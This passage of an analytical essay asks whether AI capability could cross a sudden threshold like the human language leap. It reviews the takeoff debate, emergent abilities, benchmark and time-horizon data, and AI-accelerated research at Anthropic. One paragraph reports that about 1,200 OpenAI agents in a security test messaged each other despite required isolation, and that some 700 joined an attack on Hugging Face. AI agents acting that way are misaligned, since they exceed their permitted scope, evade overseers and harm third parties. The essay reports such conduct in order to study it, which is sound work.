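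Researchers could reduce this problem by training a model only on everyday talk from a community without writing or formal mathematics, and testing whether it could reason beyond what the speakers had said. They would need far more material than anyone has collected for most such communities. The Pirahã stories that Futrell and colleagues searched for embedding contain 6,830 words, while the smaller BabyLM collection contains 10 million.

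## Whether AI capability has thresholds of the same kind

Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same parts, yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. Some writers on AI risk warn that if a fairly small change in the brain gave our ancestors language, and with it a large gain in ability, a fairly small improvement might take an AI system across a similar threshold.

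Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, defended a version of this argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which was later published as a book. He gave more of the reasoning in 2013. Natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for millions of years, although brains use a lot of energy, so the benefits of extra tissue must have kept outweighing the energy it used. Yudkowsky thinks better wiring made each addition more useful. An AI system that could improve its own design might get the same growing returns much faster.

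The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people dominate the Earth because their brains have a slightly larger set of abilities than those of other animals, which lets them pass on culture more efficiently. He expected an AI system to reach a "crossover", after which its own work would drive most of its further improvement. In 2022, Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities would begin to extend far beyond its training, much as brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers turned out to be capable of physics.

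### Three replies

Hanson answered Bostrom in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks the parts of the human mind differ only a little from those of other primates, but enough to let people pass on innovations, and that this is how we outcompeted them. In a passage from his later book *The Age of Em*, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes, he adds that sharing culture plausibly has a threshold effect, so it did not need much change in the brain. Programmers already copy and sell each other's improvements, so software has already crossed that threshold. Hanson also doubts that one project could suddenly out-innovate everyone else. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will create it alone.

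In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns became permanent. A species that began to keep what its members learned would therefore leap ahead. Pope sees no such gap in AI, because developers keep the model they train, whereas each brain starts learning from scratch and loses what it learned at death.

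The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different reply in 2018. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build machines, so that ability appeared suddenly, as a side effect of other changes. Companies do select AI systems for usefulness, so a system slightly worse than one that could transform the economy should already be worth a great deal, and progress should look continuous. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that early versions of an invention always exist but can be useless, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were not slower versions of a machine that already flew.

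Richard Ngo reviews this dispute in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and criticises Christiano's reply, but says that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast change. Christiano was also unsure, and gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Continuous progress can also be fast. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon.

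### What each argument assumes about language

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a gain within a single mind. Syntax is unlikely to have been that gain, because people who have lost their grammar to aphasia can still reason. They could credit another change in the brain, such as a better grasp of relations, but then language would no longer support their analogy.

The arguments of Hanson and Pope require a threshold in transmission, and models of how skills survive give them better support. But those models have a separate threshold for each skill, and the archaeological record shows techniques accumulating over hundreds of thousands of years. On this view the leap was large but slow, and the analogy gives little reason to expect a leap in AI capability within weeks.

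Christiano's explanation for the human leap in ability assumes that evolution was not selecting for the ability that mattered. If Pinker and Bloom are right that selection favoured language at every step, that explanation fails, although there is also less of a leap to explain. Models of cultural transmission are a harder case for him, because in them copying can improve steadily while a skill goes abruptly from dying out to lasting. So developers who steadily improve AI systems on some measure cannot assume that the consequences will arrive steadily.

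### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of a language model "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of short arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored far above chance.

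Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these leaps came from the scoring. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. The same effect appears in the ten-step recipe, where a modest gain on each step produces a leap in finished recipes.

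The criticism explains many of the curves, but the leaps still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Some leaps also remain when the scoring gives partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with such scoring, models do no better than guessing on certain tasks until their error in predicting text falls below a certain value. And in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that small models abruptly form a circuit early in training that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. This is about the closest thing in AI to what Berwick and Chomsky propose for Merge, a new operation that arrives quickly and has wide effects, though training had already adjusted the models many thousands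 of times before the circuit formed.

If a model's abilities depended only on its error in predicting text, developers could track that error to predict which abilities would come next. OpenAI published a series of such measurements in late 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. His point is fair whether or not the abilities arrived in jumps.

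### A smooth index and a steep test

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen fairly steadily, from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But a smooth index can hide abrupt changes. If an index averaged 100 tests, and the score on each jumped from 0 to 100 per cent at a different level of overall ability, the index would climb one point at a time even though every ability it measured had arrived suddenly. An ability that mattered as much as language did would still add only one point.

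A single overall score also hides differences between models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test that uses unfamiliar games, rose much more steeply. Under the standard conditions, the best score was 0.5 per cent in March 2026, 30.2 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who called Astra's result a "step change" in a comment for OpenAI's announcement.

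Some of the steepness comes from the scale. ARC Prize compares the number of moves a system makes with the number a person needs and squares the ratio, so a system that takes twice as many moves gets 25 per cent and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Any score that runs from 0 to 100 also changes slowly near both ends, which makes steady progress look like a leap in the middle. One correction is to divide the score by its distance from 100, for example 62.7 by 37.3. By that measure the best score rose about 86-fold from March to July and about fourfold from July to September, so progress did not speed up as the score climbed. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they fit rapid, continuous progress as well as they fit a threshold.

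Astra scored 99.9 per cent with its reasoning preserved, but ARC Prize does not regard even that as proof of general intelligence. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Training on similar games can also raise such scores, so a real threshold should show up as gains on many tasks that nobody trained the system for.

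### Learning that lasts

Learning from experience may be one such threshold. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so what it works out during one job is lost unless it writes notes or engineers train it again. A system that had crossed this threshold would get better at its work over six months in an office, as a new employee does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that notes are a poor substitute. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions about what went wrong. The stone-flaking experiments give this some support, since people learned that skill poorly from words alone. Astra scored better when its reasoning was preserved, which shows that retention helps within a game. That is weak evidence about whether it helps over months of work, and most tests of AI systems are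 far too short to measure that.

### Passing on what one copy learns

Hanson's reply is strongest on copying, the candidate threshold on which AI systems have the clearest advantage over people. A developer can duplicate a trained model exactly, with a transmission fidelity of 1, so no skill need be lost through copying errors.

Copying a model passes on only what it learned in training. If a thousand copies then do different jobs, engineers cannot simply combine what they learned. The copies can exchange text, as people do, or engineers can train a new model on records of their work. Crossing a threshold would mean that a method one copy discovered in the morning became a reliable skill of every other copy by the afternoon, without anyone choosing it to be passed on.

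Copies of an AI model can already exchange information on a large scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This was dangerous coordination through language, but it isn't evidence that the agents kept any skill afterwards.

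### Work on long tasks

METR also measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR calculates this by fitting a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists the results.

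| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |

Between the first row and the last, the horizon doubled about every five months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

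However, equal steps on this scale are not equally hard. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a modest improvement could have looked like a leap.

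AI capability could have a threshold of this kind if a system began to correct its mistakes as fast as it made them. The length of a task would then hardly matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If a fatal mistake were equally likely in every hour, 46 per cent at three hours would imply only 21 per cent at six. The agents did better than that, so length was not the main obstacle. The kind of work mattered more. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for running models.

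The steady rise in benchmark horizons may also overstate what the systems do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison mixes measurements with an extrapolation, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

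METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to MIT Technology Review's account of the results, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential for some abilities. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check, but good judgment is much harder to train this way.

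### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining candidate is Bostrom's crossover, which has a threshold in the strict sense. Suppose each equal step in capability takes r times as long as the one before. Better AI helpers lower r, and harder remaining problems raise it. If r is 0.8 and the first step takes a year, the next takes under ten months, and the total stays under five years however many steps follow, until some physical limit stops the process. If r is 1.2, each step takes longer than the last. A small change in r around 1 therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, much as a small change in copying can determine whether a skill lasts or disappears.

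METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying this kind of acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck ahead. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Human researchers were still directing the work.

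Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Even the shape of the curve is in dispute. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger model from early 2026, with no change in the rate afterwards, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. A larger model would produce the jump, and a feedback loop would produce the steeper slope.

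Anthropic has also set a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. The line is a sensible trigger for precautions, but it is a chosen point on a curve. A one-time gain from good assistants could double a company's pace and leave it there, with r equal to 1. To find out whether r has fallen below 1, observers need to check whether the pace keeps rising as each new model is put to work. So far, the public record contains about a year of faster progress and three unreleased models.
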